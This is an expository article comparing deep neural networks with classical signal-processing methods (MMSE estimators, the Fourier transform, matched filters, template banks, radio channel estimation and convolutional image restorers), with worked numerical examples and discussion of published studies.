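# Whether deep networks can reproduce classical signal-processing methods, and what this says about learned and engineered pipelines

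## Classical estimators, and what it means for a network to reproduce one

Signal processing is the study of how to extract information from measurements such as sound recordings, radar echoes, medical scans and radio transmissions. All measurements contain noise, and much of the field's theory involves describing the signal and the noise mathematically, then working out which calculation on the data gives the best answer. A classical method here means one derived by analysis from a stated model, not fitted to examples.

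A deep neural network is a chain of simple operations with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs are good on a large collection of examples. Monga, Li and Eldar (2019), in *Algorithm Unrolling*, contrast models that people design from the physics of a problem with models learned from data. Networks now do many of the same jobs as classical methods, so someone building a processing chain can design every step by hand (an engineered pipeline), fit every step to data (a learned one) or mix the two (a hybrid). The choice depends partly on whether training recovers what the theory already provides.

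### Estimating an unknown quantity

An estimator is a rule that turns noisy data into a guess at an unknown quantity. A detector is a rule that decides whether a signal is present. Oppenheim and Verghese (2010), in *Estimation with Minimum Mean Square Error*, distinguish the estimate, a number, from the estimator, the function that produces it. A trained network is also a function, so comparing it with a classical method means comparing two functions.

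Suppose the unknown quantity $Y$ and the measurement $X$ have a known joint probability distribution. The minimum mean square error (MMSE) estimator is the function with the smallest possible average squared error, and it equals the mean of the unknown given the data:

$$\hat y(x) = E[Y \mid X = x].$$

The average squared distance to a set of values is smallest at their mean. A measurement narrows the plausible values, so the best guess is the mean of those that remain, called the conditional mean. Because this estimator may take any form, no other can have a lower average squared error under the same model. However, computing it requires the whole conditional distribution, which is usually hard to obtain.

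The linear MMSE estimator is the common compromise. It is the best estimator among those that add up weighted measurements and a constant:

$$\hat y_{\text{lin}}(x) = \mu_Y + C_{YX} C_{XX}^{-1}(x - \mu_X),$$

where the $\mu$ are means and the $C$ are covariances. Those means and covariances are all it requires. When the variables are jointly Gaussian the conditional mean is itself linear, and the two estimators coincide. For signals whose statistics do not change over time, engineers know the linear version as the Wiener filter.

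Oppenheim and Verghese work through an example in which an antenna's angular position is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and a sensor adds noise uniformly distributed between −2 and 2. Always guessing 0 gives a mean squared error of 1/3. The linear estimator divides the reading by five and reduces the error to 4/15. The MMSE estimator reduces it to 1/4. It returns 0 for any reading between −1 and 1, because every position is still equally plausible. For readings above 1 it returns half the excess over 1, and below −1 the rule is mirrored. Using the raw reading as the estimate gives an error of 4/3, four times the error from always guessing 0.

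A different standard applies when the unknown is a fixed number with no probability distribution of its own. An estimator is unbiased if its guesses average out to the true value, whatever that value is. The Cramér-Rao bound sets a floor under the variance of every such estimator. *Newtonized Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2015) gives the general form, which for a single parameter $\theta$ becomes

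$$\operatorname{var}(\hat\theta) \ge \frac{1}{F(\theta)}, \qquad F(\theta) = E\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(x\mid\theta)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The Fisher information $F$ measures how sharply the probability of the data changes with $\theta$. For 25 readings of a constant, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, the lower bound on variance is 1/25, and the plain average of the readings attains it. The bound applies only to unbiased estimators. MMSE estimators shift their estimates towards values that are common in the population, so their average squared error can fall below the bound. The same is true of a network trained on squared error.

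### Finding frequencies

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites $N$ evenly spaced samples as $N$ coefficients, one per frequency:

$$\tilde x[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}.$$

Each coefficient of the discrete Fourier transform (DFT) is the correlation of the data with one complex sinusoid. The DFT is exactly invertible and assumes nothing about noise, so optimality matters only for the estimates computed from its coefficients. The squared magnitudes of the coefficients form the periodogram, which *Non-ergodic statistics and spectral density estimation* (2022) treats as a standard estimate of spectral density, the distribution of a signal's power over frequency. The periodogram is a rough estimate of the whole spectrum because its scatter at each frequency does not shrink as the recording gets longer.

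The periodogram works much better for one sinusoid in white Gaussian noise (noise with independent samples of equal variance). Its highest peak, searched over all frequencies, is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the frequency, meaning the value that makes the observed data most probable. *Variational Bayes Inference in Digital Receivers* (2018) credits this result to Rife and Boorstyn in 1974. It adds that the mean squared error approaches the Cramér-Rao bound at a high signal-to-noise ratio (SNR, the strength of the signal relative to the noise), but rises steeply below a certain SNR because noise peaks elsewhere in the spectrum begin to exceed the signal's peak.

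The classical periodogram can also be derived from least squares. *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* (2017) discusses a variant for unevenly spaced data, which gives exactly the result of fitting a sinusoid by least squares at each frequency and recording how good the fit is. When the spacing is even, this variant reduces to the classical periodogram.

### Detecting a known waveform

A detector can make two errors: a false alarm, when it reports a signal in pure noise, and a miss. The Neyman-Pearson criterion fixes the tolerable false alarm probability at some value $\alpha$ and asks for the fewest misses. As Nowak (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson Detectors*, proves, the answer is to compare the probability of the data under the two hypotheses and report a signal when

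$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} > \lambda,$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that false alarms occur with probability $\alpha$. No other test with the same false alarm probability detects more signals.

The matched filter is this test for one known signal in Gaussian noise. In white noise, the logarithm of the ratio is a constant plus a multiple of the correlation $\sum_n x[n]s[n]$ between the data and the expected waveform $s$, so the test compares the correlation with a threshold. *Pulse Detection and Matched Filters* (Pauly, 2026) describes how a radar receiver declares an echo when the correlation with the transmitted pulse rises above the level expected from noise.

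The waveform $s = (1, 2, 2)$ has energy $1 + 4 + 4 = 9$. In white Gaussian noise of variance 1, the correlation of the received samples with $s$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt 9 = 3$. Its mean is 0 when only noise is present and 9 when the signal is present. For a false alarm probability of 1%, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above zero, at 6.98.

If the data are $(1.4, 1.1, 2.3)$, the correlation is $1.4 + 2.2 + 4.6 = 8.2$, and the detector reports a signal. If they are $(2.9, -0.6, 1.3)$, the correlation is $2.9 - 1.2 + 2.6 = 4.3$, and the detector reports no signal, even though this recording has a larger peak and more total energy. The detector detects 75% of signals of this strength. A detector that used only the second sample would detect 37% at the same false alarm rate. Lowering the false alarm probability to 0.1% raises the matched filter's threshold to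 9.27 and reduces detection to 46%.

*Everything you always wanted to know about matched filters* (Vio and Andreani, 2021) states that the matched filter assumes a waveform known up to its amplitude and additive, stationary Gaussian noise with known covariance $C$. When noise samples are correlated, the statistic becomes $x^T C^{-1} s$, which is equivalent to flattening the noise spectrum before correlating the data $x$ with the waveform $s$. The amplitude can be unknown because the same filter and false alarm threshold apply at every signal strength.

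Other departures from the matched filter's assumptions do more harm. In white noise that is not Gaussian, the matched filter still gives the highest output SNR of any linear filter, but it does not necessarily make the fewest errors, as Oppenheim and Verghese (2010) point out in *Signal Detection*. If the arrival time is unknown, the detector must slide the template along the data and take the highest peak, and every additional position adds another chance of a false alarm. Vio and Andreani simulated a noisy map with a single source whose peak, taken alone, had a false alarm probability of about 0.02%. The probability that noise would produce a peak that high somewhere in the map was about 12%. If the waveform is uncertain, the usual remedy is a template bank, which applies a matched filter for each of a set of waveforms covering the possible signals. According to *Generalized Approach to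 Matched Filtering using Neural Networks* (2021), a template bank lacks the optimality that the matched filter has for a single known signal.

### Convolutional layers

The convolutional network is the architecture closest to this material. Each of its layers slides a set of short filters along the input, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function. In the notation of Stanković and Mandic (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Demystified*, filter $k$ with $M$ weights produces

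$$y_k[n] = \max\Big\{0,\ \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} w_k[m]\,x[n+m] + b_k\Big\}.$$

The function $\max\{0,\cdot\}$ is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. The sum is a sliding correlation, so Stanković and Mandic describe a layer as a bank of matched filters. With weights $(1, 2, 2)$ and constant $-6.98$, such a unit outputs 1.22 for the first recording above and 0 for the second, so the constant acts as the threshold. Their description fits the form of the computation, but the weights need not equal $C^{-1}s$ for any actual signal, because training sets them to whatever lowers the error on the examples. Deeper layers also correlate the outputs of earlier layers rather than the data.

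Reusing each filter at every position greatly reduces the number of weights. Sixteen filters of length 3 have 64 parameters, including biases, while a layer that connected sixteen outputs to all 1,000 input samples would have 16,016.

That saving comes with an assumption about the data. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose some solutions over others that also fit its data. Ting (2025), in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, takes the idea from Tom Mitchell, who showed in 1980 that a learner with no such bias can only memorise its examples. A classical method's assumptions are formulas for signal and noise, while a network's are in its architecture and the details of its training.

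The best-known bias of convolutional networks is translation equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. A sliding matched filter is also equivariant, because it assumes that the noise has the same statistics everywhere and that the signal may start at any time. In practice the property is approximate, because it fails near the edges of a recording and, in layers that skip positions to save computation, for small shifts. It can also be the wrong assumption for the data. In stellar spectra, the same line shape has different physical meanings at different wavelengths, and Ting reports that convolutional networks did worse on such spectra than plain networks without shared filters.

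A network is also limited by its receptive field, the stretch of input that can influence one output value. Five layers of length-3 filters, with no skipped positions, give a receptive field of 11 samples. Such a network cannot correlate its input with a waveform 1,000 samples long, however much data it trains on.

### Representing, learning and matching

The statement that a network "reproduces" a classical method can mean three things, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

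A network can represent a method if some setting of its weights computes it. The antenna problem has a tiny example. Two ReLU units suffice for the MMSE estimator, since

$$\hat y(x) = \tfrac12\max\{0,\,x-1\} - \tfrac12\max\{0,\,-x-1\}.$$

Showing that a network can represent a classical estimator requires a construction or a proof, and exact constructions exist for matched filters. More generally, the universal approximation theorem, which Ting cites, guarantees that a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The theorem is weak support for anything practical because it gives no method for finding the weights, and Ting notes that a network with few built-in assumptions needs extensive data to find the right function among so many.

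A network learns a classical method if training arrives at it. Training can fail to do so even when the network is able to represent the method, so constructing suitable weights by hand does not show that training will produce them. Evidence of learning has to come from mathematical analysis of what training minimises, or from comparing the weights and outputs of trained networks with the known formula, preferably over several runs from different random starts. Inspecting trained networks is laborious, and Monga and colleagues observe that a generic network has too many weights for anyone to read off what it has learned.

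Matching means only that the trained network performs as well as the classical method. Here one runs both on the same data, and for detectors at the same false alarm rate, and counts errors. How much a tie proves depends on the task. For squared error it proves a good deal. Oppenheim and Verghese show that the error of the MMSE estimator is uncorrelated with every function of the data, and it follows that any other estimator $f$ has a mean squared error of

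$$E[(Y-f(X))^2] = E[(Y-\hat y(X))^2] + E[(f(X)-\hat y(X))^2].$$

A network that scores 0.26 on the antenna problem, where the optimum is 0.25, must therefore lie within 0.1 of the MMSE estimator in root-mean-square terms. It computes nearly the same function, at least on readings that the model can produce. The score does not measure how the network behaves on other readings. For a reading of 5, which is impossible under the model, the two-unit network above would output 2, a position the antenna cannot take. A network that levelled off at 1 would have the same score.

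Equal performance also doesn't show that two methods compute the answer in the same way. Sometimes the difference is harmless. Vio and Andreani show that the matched filter gives the same test as a least-squares fit of the waveform's amplitude, so two programs with different arithmetic can implement the same detector. In frequency estimation, the difference can matter. *A robust sub-linear time R-FFAST algorithm for computing a sparse DFT* (2015) describes an estimator that needs far less computation than the periodogram and also attains the Cramér-Rao bound, but only at moderately high SNR. A comparison using only strong signals would not distinguish the two.

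In simulations, unlike in recorded data, the best possible score is known. If the simulated noise is Gaussian and the one waveform is known, no network can beat the matched filter, so an apparent win is a sign of an error in the test. Vio and Andreani trace several published improvements on the matched filter to wrong assumptions and incorrect simulations. On recorded data, a network may win because the real noise departs from the classical model or because the classical detector was badly set up.

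## Networks built by hand to compute a classical method exactly

A network with suitable weights set by hand returns the classical answer for every input, apart from rounding. Setting the weights takes a few lines for the Fourier transform and a little more work for a template bank. One MMSE estimator from radio communication becomes a convolutional network only under assumptions that real channels violate.

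### The Fourier transform as one layer

Each coefficient of the DFT is a weighted sum of the samples, and a weighted sum is also what a network unit computes before its nonlinear function. Splitting the complex exponential into its real and imaginary parts gives two real units per frequency:

$$\mathrm{Re}\,\tilde x[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\cos\frac{2\pi kn}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{Im}\,\tilde x[k] = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\sin\frac{2\pi kn}{N}.$$

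The whole transform is therefore one linear layer whose weights are cosines and sines. With four samples, the weights for frequency 1 are $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ and $(0, -1, 0, 1)$. For the data $(3, 1, 1, 2)$, the outputs are 2 and 1, so the coefficient is $2 + i$ and its power is 5.

A 512-point transform written this way has $2 \times 512 \times 512 = 524{,}288$ real weights. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), the algorithm that most software uses, computes the same coefficients in a few thousand operations by reusing partial sums. Nye and Saxe (2018), in *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, coded the FFT by hand as a deep linear network in which every unit has just two nonzero incoming weights. Training recovered this solution only from starting weights very close to it. For 512 points, the network has nine layers and 9,216 nonzero complex weights.

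A spectrogram shows how the power at each frequency changes during a recording. The usual way to make one is to apply the DFT to short, overlapping windows. *nnAudio* (Cheuk, Anderson and colleagues, 2019) describes a software library that does this with a convolutional layer. For each frequency, the library creates a cosine filter and a sine filter, both as long as the window (2,048 samples by default). It multiplies both by a curve that fades towards zero at the ends, because an abrupt cut would add spurious high frequencies. The filters move along the recording in steps of 512 samples, which sets how much neighbouring windows overlap. The library then combines each pair of outputs into a magnitude.

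That last step requires squaring, which a finite number of ReLU units can only approximate because they compute piecewise linear functions. The exact network therefore contains an operation that ordinary convolutional networks lack.

Other audio transforms need further layers. A mel spectrogram groups frequencies into bands that follow perceived pitch, and nnAudio computes it by adding a linear layer whose weights form triangular bands. The constant-Q transform spaces its frequencies like musical notes and shortens its window as the frequency rises, so every window holds the same number of cycles. For the range of a piano, with 24 frequencies per octave and 44,100 samples a second, the longest filter has 54,727 samples and the shortest about 360.

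Cheuk and colleagues checked the outputs against librosa, a widely used audio library, on sine sweeps, an impulse and a piano scale. Ordinary spectrograms agreed within a relative tolerance of 1% and mel spectrograms within 0.01%, with a small absolute tolerance added. The constant-Q transforms agreed only within a relative tolerance of 2, which allows differences of up to twice the reference value. They attribute this to librosa's algorithm, which repeatedly halves the sampling rate to save computation and so introduces faint errors that their default version avoids. The constant-Q transform has several versions, and a network can match only one of them exactly.

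The layer does far more arithmetic than the FFT, but GPUs run convolutions quickly. On one machine, librosa took 983 minutes to make 34 kinds of spectrogram from MusicNet, a collection of music recordings, and nnAudio took 99. On two desktop computers, librosa took 634 and 445 minutes, and nnAudio took 262 and 145 respectively. Since librosa ran on the CPU and nnAudio on a GPU, these times reflect the hardware as much as the method.

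Training can change the layer's weights like any others. To test whether this helps, Cheuk and colleagues generated 109,250 pure sine waves and trained small networks to output the frequency. They used a window of only 64 samples, so the spectrogram had 33 frequencies, about 690 Hz apart. Networks with a trainable first layer had a lower squared error than networks with a fixed one for all three transforms. The trained filters still resembled the original sinusoids but had gained higher frequencies, so the layer no longer computed a Fourier transform. The altered filters suited the small network behind them, but the test does not show that they improve on classical frequency estimation, because it did not include a search for the periodogram's highest peak over all frequencies, which would do very well on a clean sine wave.

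### Template banks as networks

A template bank reports a signal if the largest of its $k$ correlations exceeds a threshold. In *Generalized Approach to Matched Filtering using Neural Networks*, Yan and colleagues write this rule as a one-layer network called MNet-Shallow. Each row of its weight matrix is a template, its biases are zero, and it outputs the largest of the $k$ results using max pooling, a standard network operation.

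Their second version, MNet-Deep, replaces the pooling with ReLU units. Writing $\phi(t) = \max\{0, t\}$,

$$\max(a, b) = \phi(b) - \phi(-b) + \phi(a - b).$$

For $a = 2.2$ and $b = -1$, the three ReLU outputs are 0, 1 and 3.2, and the result is $0 - 1 + 3.2 = 2.2$, the larger of the two. Comparing numbers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, finds the largest of 1,000 correlations in 11 layers. Both networks give the same output as the template bank for any templates and any data, so a network can represent this detector.

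The template bank is not itself the best detector, however. The matched filter owes its optimality to having a single known signal, for which the likelihood ratio rises with the correlation. When the signal could be any of several waveforms, each with unit energy and a prior probability $p_i$, the likelihood ratio becomes an average over them:

$$\lambda(x) = \sum_i p_i \exp\!\left(\frac{\langle s_i, x\rangle - 1/2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

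where $\langle s_i, x\rangle$ is the correlation with template $s_i$. The largest correlation does not determine this average, so the two can rank the same recordings differently.

Suppose the templates are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, equally likely, and the noise variance is 1. The correlations are then just the two samples. For the recording $(2, 2)$, both exponentials equal $e^{1.5} = 4.48$, and so does their average. For $(2.2, -1)$, they are 5.47 and 0.22, with an average of 2.85. The bank scores the first recording 2.0 and the second 2.2. With a threshold of 2.1, it would report a signal only in the second, although the first is stronger evidence of a signal.

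The likelihood ratio uses prior probabilities and the bank does not, so Yan and colleagues also consider the minimax criterion, which needs no prior and favors the detector with the lowest miss rate on whichever signal is hardest to detect. In the example, both detectors treat the two templates alike, so each misses both signals equally often and its worst miss rate equals its average. The likelihood ratio has the lower average, so it is also better under this criterion. Adding templates from the same family would not improve the bank, because it already contains every possible signal.

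A small change to the weights repairs the ranking. The function

$$\max\{x_1 - 0.69,\ x_2 - 0.69,\ \tfrac12 (x_1 + x_2)\}$$

scores the first recording 2.0 and the second 1.51. It is still an MNet-Shallow network, but with nonzero constants and a third row, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, that matches neither signal. The three expressions are straight-line approximations to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, up to a constant, and more rows would bring the fit closer.

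This repair works because the noise is Gaussian. The recordings that MNet-Shallow classifies as noise form a convex set, meaning that any point on the line between two of them is also classified as noise. Yan and colleagues prove that the optimal detector has the same property in white Gaussian noise. In other noise, such as Laplace noise, which produces large values more often, the optimal detector's set may not be convex. When it isn't, MNet-Shallow cannot match the optimal detector with any number of templates, whereas MNet-Deep can represent non-convex sets.

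Training can find better weights without deriving them. Yan and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the function with the lowest average training loss is an increasing function of the likelihood ratio $\lambda$, which makes it an optimal detector. With squared loss and equal numbers of signal and noise examples, the function is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, or 0.82 and 0.74 for the two recordings above. The theorem does not establish whether training reaches this minimum.

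Yan and colleagues used 385 hours of noise recorded in August 2017 by one detector of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. They added simulated signals from pairs of merging black holes, each of 40 to 50 solar masses, at an SNR of 9 and always at the same position in a 0.3-second stretch. Both networks started as exact template banks with 1,000 random templates and were then trained on 2.62 million segments. The comparison was with an ordinary bank of 10,000 templates. Yan and colleagues drew 30 such banks at random and kept the best result at each false alarm rate, which favours the classical method.

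On 2 million test segments, both trained networks missed fewer signals than the banks at false alarm rates above 0.005%. MNet-Deep did slightly better than MNet-Shallow. In a separate run at an SNR of 5, MNet-Shallow trained for the minimax criterion lowered the worst miss rate and roughly equalled the banks on average.

These gains improve on the template bank, but a rate of 0.005% is one false alarm in 20,000 segments. The overlapping segments start every 0.3 seconds, so that rate would produce a false alarm about every 100 minutes, far too often for a search for rare events. The cause of the gains is also unclear. The networks were trained on the same population of signals they were tested on, and the banks did not use that information. A classical detector that averaged the exponentials instead of taking the maximum would have used it, and would have shown how much of the gain came from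 the recorded noise being non-Gaussian. The comparison also did not include a network that started from random weights, so it does not show how much the exact starting point helped.

### The MMSE estimator of a radio channel

In mobile communication, a base station must estimate how a phone's signal reaches each of its $M$ antennas. The phone sends a known training signal, which the base station processes into the measurement $y = h + z$. The vector $h$, called the channel, holds one complex number per antenna, and $z$ is white Gaussian noise of known variance $\sigma^2$.

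The channel depends on parameters $\delta$, such as the directions from which the signal arrives. If $\delta$ is known, the channel is Gaussian with covariance $C_\delta$, and the linear MMSE estimator is optimal:

$$\hat h = W_\delta\, y, \qquad W_\delta = C_\delta (C_\delta + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}.$$

In practice $\delta$ is unknown. The MMSE estimator then averages the filters $W_\delta$, weighting each by the probability of its $\delta$ given the data, and applies the average to $y$. The filter depends on the data, so the estimator is no longer linear. For most models the average has no closed form. Neumann, Wiese and Utschick (2017), in *Learning the MMSE Channel Estimator*, reduce it to a small convolutional network by making three assumptions:

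1. The parameters take one of $N$ equally likely values. The average becomes a finite sum whose weights are a softmax, which means that they are exponentials divided by their total. This is already a network with one hidden layer, but running it takes on the order of $M^2N$ operations.
2. One transform $Q$ turns every filter into a simple list of multipliers, $W_i = Q^H \operatorname{diag}(w_i)\, Q$, where $Q^H$ is the conjugate transpose of $Q$. For a long row of evenly spaced antennas the DFT nearly does this. The softmax then depends on the data only through $\hat c = |Qy|^2/\sigma^2$, which is a scaled periodogram taken across the antennas instead of over time.
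3. The lists $w_i$ are shifted copies of a single list $w_0$. This is roughly true when the signal arrives along one path, because a change of direction moves the power spectrum without much changing its shape.

The third assumption turns the remaining matrix products into circular convolutions, and the estimator becomes

$$\hat w = w_0 * \operatorname{softmax}(\tilde w_0 * \hat c + b), \qquad \hat h = Q^H \operatorname{diag}(\hat w)\, Q\, y,$$

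where $\tilde w_0$ is $w_0$ in reverse order and the constants $b$ follow from the filters. With the FFT the cost grows only as $M \log M$. The first convolution compares the periodogram with the pattern expected from each direction, much as a bank of matched filters would. The softmax converts these scores into probabilities, and the second convolution averages the filters accordingly.

In a toy version, the signal arrives from exactly one of four possible directions with nine times the noise power. Then $w_0 = (0.9, 0, 0, 0)$, and the constants cancel because they are equal. If $\hat c = (1, 6, 0.5, 2)$, the scores are 0.9, 5.4, 0.45 and 1.8, and the softmax gives probabilities of 0.011, 0.956, 0.007 and 0.026. The estimator keeps 86% of the second coefficient and less than 3% of each of the others. The linear MMSE estimator must use the same multipliers whatever the data, and would keep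 69% of each coefficient.

The network is the MMSE estimator when the assumptions hold. If they fail, training can choose other values for the two filters and the constants while keeping the network's form. The trained version also has a second set of constants. The formula is one member of this larger class, so the best network in the class has an average error no higher than the formula's. Restricting the class to convolutions reduces the number of values to learn from the order of $M^2N$ to the order of $M$.

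Neumann and colleagues tested the formula in simulations. With a single path and an SNR of 0 dB, it was nearly as accurate as versions that drop the second or third assumption and need more computation, and the differences shrank as the number of antennas grew. This left little for training to improve. With three paths of different strengths, the shifted-copies assumption fails, and the formula performed poorly. Training the softmax network recovered part of the lost accuracy. A network with ReLU in place of the softmax performed much better still and beat the estimator that makes only the first two assumptions, which needs more computation than the formula. They attribute the ReLU network's advantage over that estimator to the grid, since $16M$ samples no longer cover the possible combinations of angles and strengths.

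The ReLU network has one hidden layer and computes a piecewise linear function, so it cannot equal the softmax formula, yet it was the best of the estimators that need little computation. It kept the Fourier transform, the periodogram as input, and one multiplier per frequency, and this structure seems to have mattered more than being able to reproduce the formula exactly.

The derivation also gave little help with training. Neumann and colleagues took the architecture from the formula but started the weights at random, and training often got stuck in poor solutions, especially with many antennas. They therefore trained first for an eighth of the antennas, then doubled the number of antennas three times, stretching the learned filters by interpolation at each step. This works because the entries of $w_0$ are samples of a smooth curve. In 50 runs each for 64 and 128 antennas, the staged procedure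 was much less likely to get stuck.

In *Learning The MMSE Channel Predictor* (2019), Turan and Utschick applied the same reasoning to predicting how the channel of a moving user will change. The derived formula supplied both the architecture and the starting weights. After training, the network outperformed a linear MMSE predictor that assumes a standard spectrum for the motion.

### Later tests of the channel estimator

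The 2017 simulations drew their training and test channels from the same statistical model. Turan and Utschick (2019), in *Reproducible Evaluation of Neural Network Based Channel Estimators And Predictors*, used channels computed by ray tracing for a street scene at 60 GHz, with 16 antennas. For a base station with a clear line of sight to the users, training improved on the untrained formula. For one without a line of sight, the formula did worse, particularly at high SNR, and training made up the loss. At both stations, the trained network performed about as well as a sparse-recovery method whose settings were chosen using the true channel. Turan and Utschick randomly assigned grid points 20 cm apart to the training and test sets, so the test measured how well the network interpolated between training locations on the same street.

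*A Low-Complexity MIMO Channel Estimator* (2021) extended the construction to phones with several antennas. With 64 antennas at the base station and two at the phone, the untrained formula performed reasonably only when the signal arrived in a single cluster of paths. The trained ReLU network beat the other practical methods whether there were one, three or ten clusters. An estimator that makes only the first assumption did nearly as well as one that knows the true covariance with few clusters but fell behind as the number grew.

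The strongest rival came from the same conditional-mean formula. It uses a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the channels as a blend of $K$ Gaussian distributions fitted to examples. The estimator computes one linear MMSE filter per component and averages the results, weighted by their probabilities. This is the first step above with a fitted mixture in place of the assumed grid, and with $K = 1$ it is the ordinary linear estimator. *An Asymptotically MSE-Optimal Estimator based on Gaussian Mixture Models* (2021) proves that the output converges to that of the MMSE estimator as $K$ grows, for any continuous distribution of channels, provided that the matrix relating the channel to the measurement is invertible. The convolutional network has no such guarantee, and its form limits how close it can get.

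In the simulations of *An Asymptotically Optimal Approximation of the Conditional Mean Channel Estimator* (2021), the convolutional network performed well at medium SNR, and the mixture estimator matched or beat it overall. In one test, only the mixture estimator still improved on least squares at high SNR, where least squares simply returns the measurement unchanged.

Since then, researchers have used learning mainly to model the channels. Fesl, Baur and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Generative Prior for Low-Complexity MIMO Channel Estimation*, train a diffusion model, a network that removes noise in many small steps, and report lower errors than other estimators with learned channel models. Their small convolutional network still works on Fourier-transformed channels, where most coefficients are close to zero. *Semi-Blind Strategies for MMSE Channel Estimation Utilizing Generative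 Priors* (2025) still estimates the conditional mean. It learns the hidden variable that makes the channel Gaussian, using either a mixture model or a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few random variables.

The size of the learned part now varies widely between these methods. *One-Step Generative Channel Estimation via Average Velocity Field* (2025) replaces the many steps of a diffusion model with one, using a convolutional network of 55,000 parameters. In the paper's comparison, the linear MMSE estimator uses about a million parameters because it stores a full covariance matrix, and the Gaussian mixture uses 135 million.

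## What a convolutional network computes when it minimises squared error

Neumann and colleagues started from a formula for the MMSE estimator and arranged it as a network. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) work in the opposite direction in *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers*. They train ordinary convolutional networks to restore images, then look for a formula that gives the same outputs. Their formula has no trained weights, but it contains the whole training set, so it is not a classical method.

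### Three estimators from one training set

The problem is to recover an image $x$ from a measurement

$$y = Ax + e,$$

where $A$ is a known matrix and $e$ is white Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. In denoising, $A$ changes nothing. In inpainting it sets a block of pixels to zero, and in deconvolution it blurs the image. In accelerated magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), it takes the Fourier transform and keeps only some of the coefficients, because a scanner that measures fewer of them finishes sooner.

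Training on squared error favours the function with the lowest average error over the training images and random noise. That average treats the training set $\mathcal D$ as the complete list of images that $x$ could be. If the function may take any form, the best one is the conditional mean, which for a finite list is

$$\hat x(y) = \sum_{x \in \mathcal D} x\, w(x\mid y), \qquad w(x \mid y) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|y - Ax\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

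Each weight is the probability that training image $x$ produced the measurement $y$. At low noise, almost all the weight goes to the training image whose measurement is closest to $y$, and the estimator returns that image. The estimator memorises, because its outputs are always mixtures of training images, even when the true image is very different from them.

A convolutional network cannot compute every function, so Nguyen and colleagues add two restrictions, the first of which is translation equivariance. The equivariant function with the lowest squared error outputs a weighted average of the training images in every shifted position. For denoising, this is the same as adding all the shifted copies to the training set. This is not true for inpainting, because the missing block stays in place when the scene moves. In both tasks, the outputs are still mixtures of whole images.

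The second restriction is locality: the output at a pixel may depend only on a patch of $P$ pixels around it, as in a network with a small receptive field. With both restrictions, the best function is the local and translation-equivariant MMSE estimator, or LE-MMSE. For denoising, its output at pixel $n'$ is

$$\hat x[n'] = \sum_{x \in \mathcal D}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x[n]\, w_{n',n}(x \mid y), \qquad w_{n',n}(x \mid y) = \frac{1}{Z_{n'}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|y[\omega_{n'}] - x[\omega_n]\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

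where $\omega_n$ is the patch centred on pixel $n$. The formula compares the noisy patch around $n'$ with every patch in every training image. The weight $w_{n',n}(x \mid y)$ is the probability that the noisy patch is a copy of patch $n$ of image $x$ with noise added, if all training patches are equally likely beforehand. The constant $Z_{n'}$ makes the weights add up to 1. The output is then the weighted average of the patches' central pixels. These are softmax weights, like those in the channel estimator.

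The construction resembles that of the linear MMSE estimator but allows different functions. Nguyen and colleagues show that each restricted estimator is the allowed function closest, in mean square, to the conditional mean. Adding a restriction therefore cannot lower the error on the training images, so any benefit has to appear on new images.

### How locality stops memorisation

Suppose the training set contains only the signal $(0, 1)$ and signals wrap around, so shifting $(0, 1)$ by one sample gives $(1, 0)$. The noisy input is $(0.8, 0.8)$, the noise standard deviation is 0.5, and the patch is one sample wide.

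The unconstrained estimator returns $(0, 1)$, as it would for any input. The equivariant estimator has two candidates, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. Both are at a squared distance of 0.68 from the input, so each gets half the weight and the output is $(0.5, 0.5)$. The local estimator handles each sample separately, and its candidates are the values 0 and 1. Their unnormalised weights are

$$e^{-0.8^2/0.5} = 0.278, \qquad e^{-0.2^2/0.5} = 0.923,$$

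so both outputs are $0.923/(0.923 + 0.278) = 0.77$.

The samples of any weighted average of $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ add up to 1, while those of $(0.77, 0.77)$ add up to 1.54, so the local estimator's output cannot be an average of whole training signals. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, it would return almost exactly $(1, 1)$, a new signal assembled from pieces of the training signal. At low noise, for a training signal of ten samples containing both zeros and ones, the unconstrained estimator has one possible output, the equivariant one has at most ten, and the local one has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

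Wider patches overlap, so neighbouring outputs must roughly agree, which allows fewer combinations, but the advantage over whole images is still large. A set of 10,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels gives the unconstrained estimator 10,000 examples, each with 3,072 values. The local estimator with 5 × 5 patches has about 10 million examples, each with 75 values, so a close match to a new input is far more likely.

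The same reasoning applies when the data are discrete. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) studies images made of symbols with $K$ possible values, which the noise replaces at random. Locality reduces the number of possible configurations from $K^{HW}$ for an $H \times W$ image to $K^{w^2}$ for a patch of width $w$, which is only 512 for a 3 × 3 patch of a black-and-white image. The effect fades for small training sets, large $K$ and large patches, and the estimator goes back to matching whole images when the patch covers the image.

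Copying still happens within patches. Nguyen and colleagues traced each output pixel to the training image that contributed most of its weight. At low noise, large connected regions came from a single training image. As the noise increased, more patches shared the weight and the patchwork faded.

### Non-local means, and an estimator without a prior

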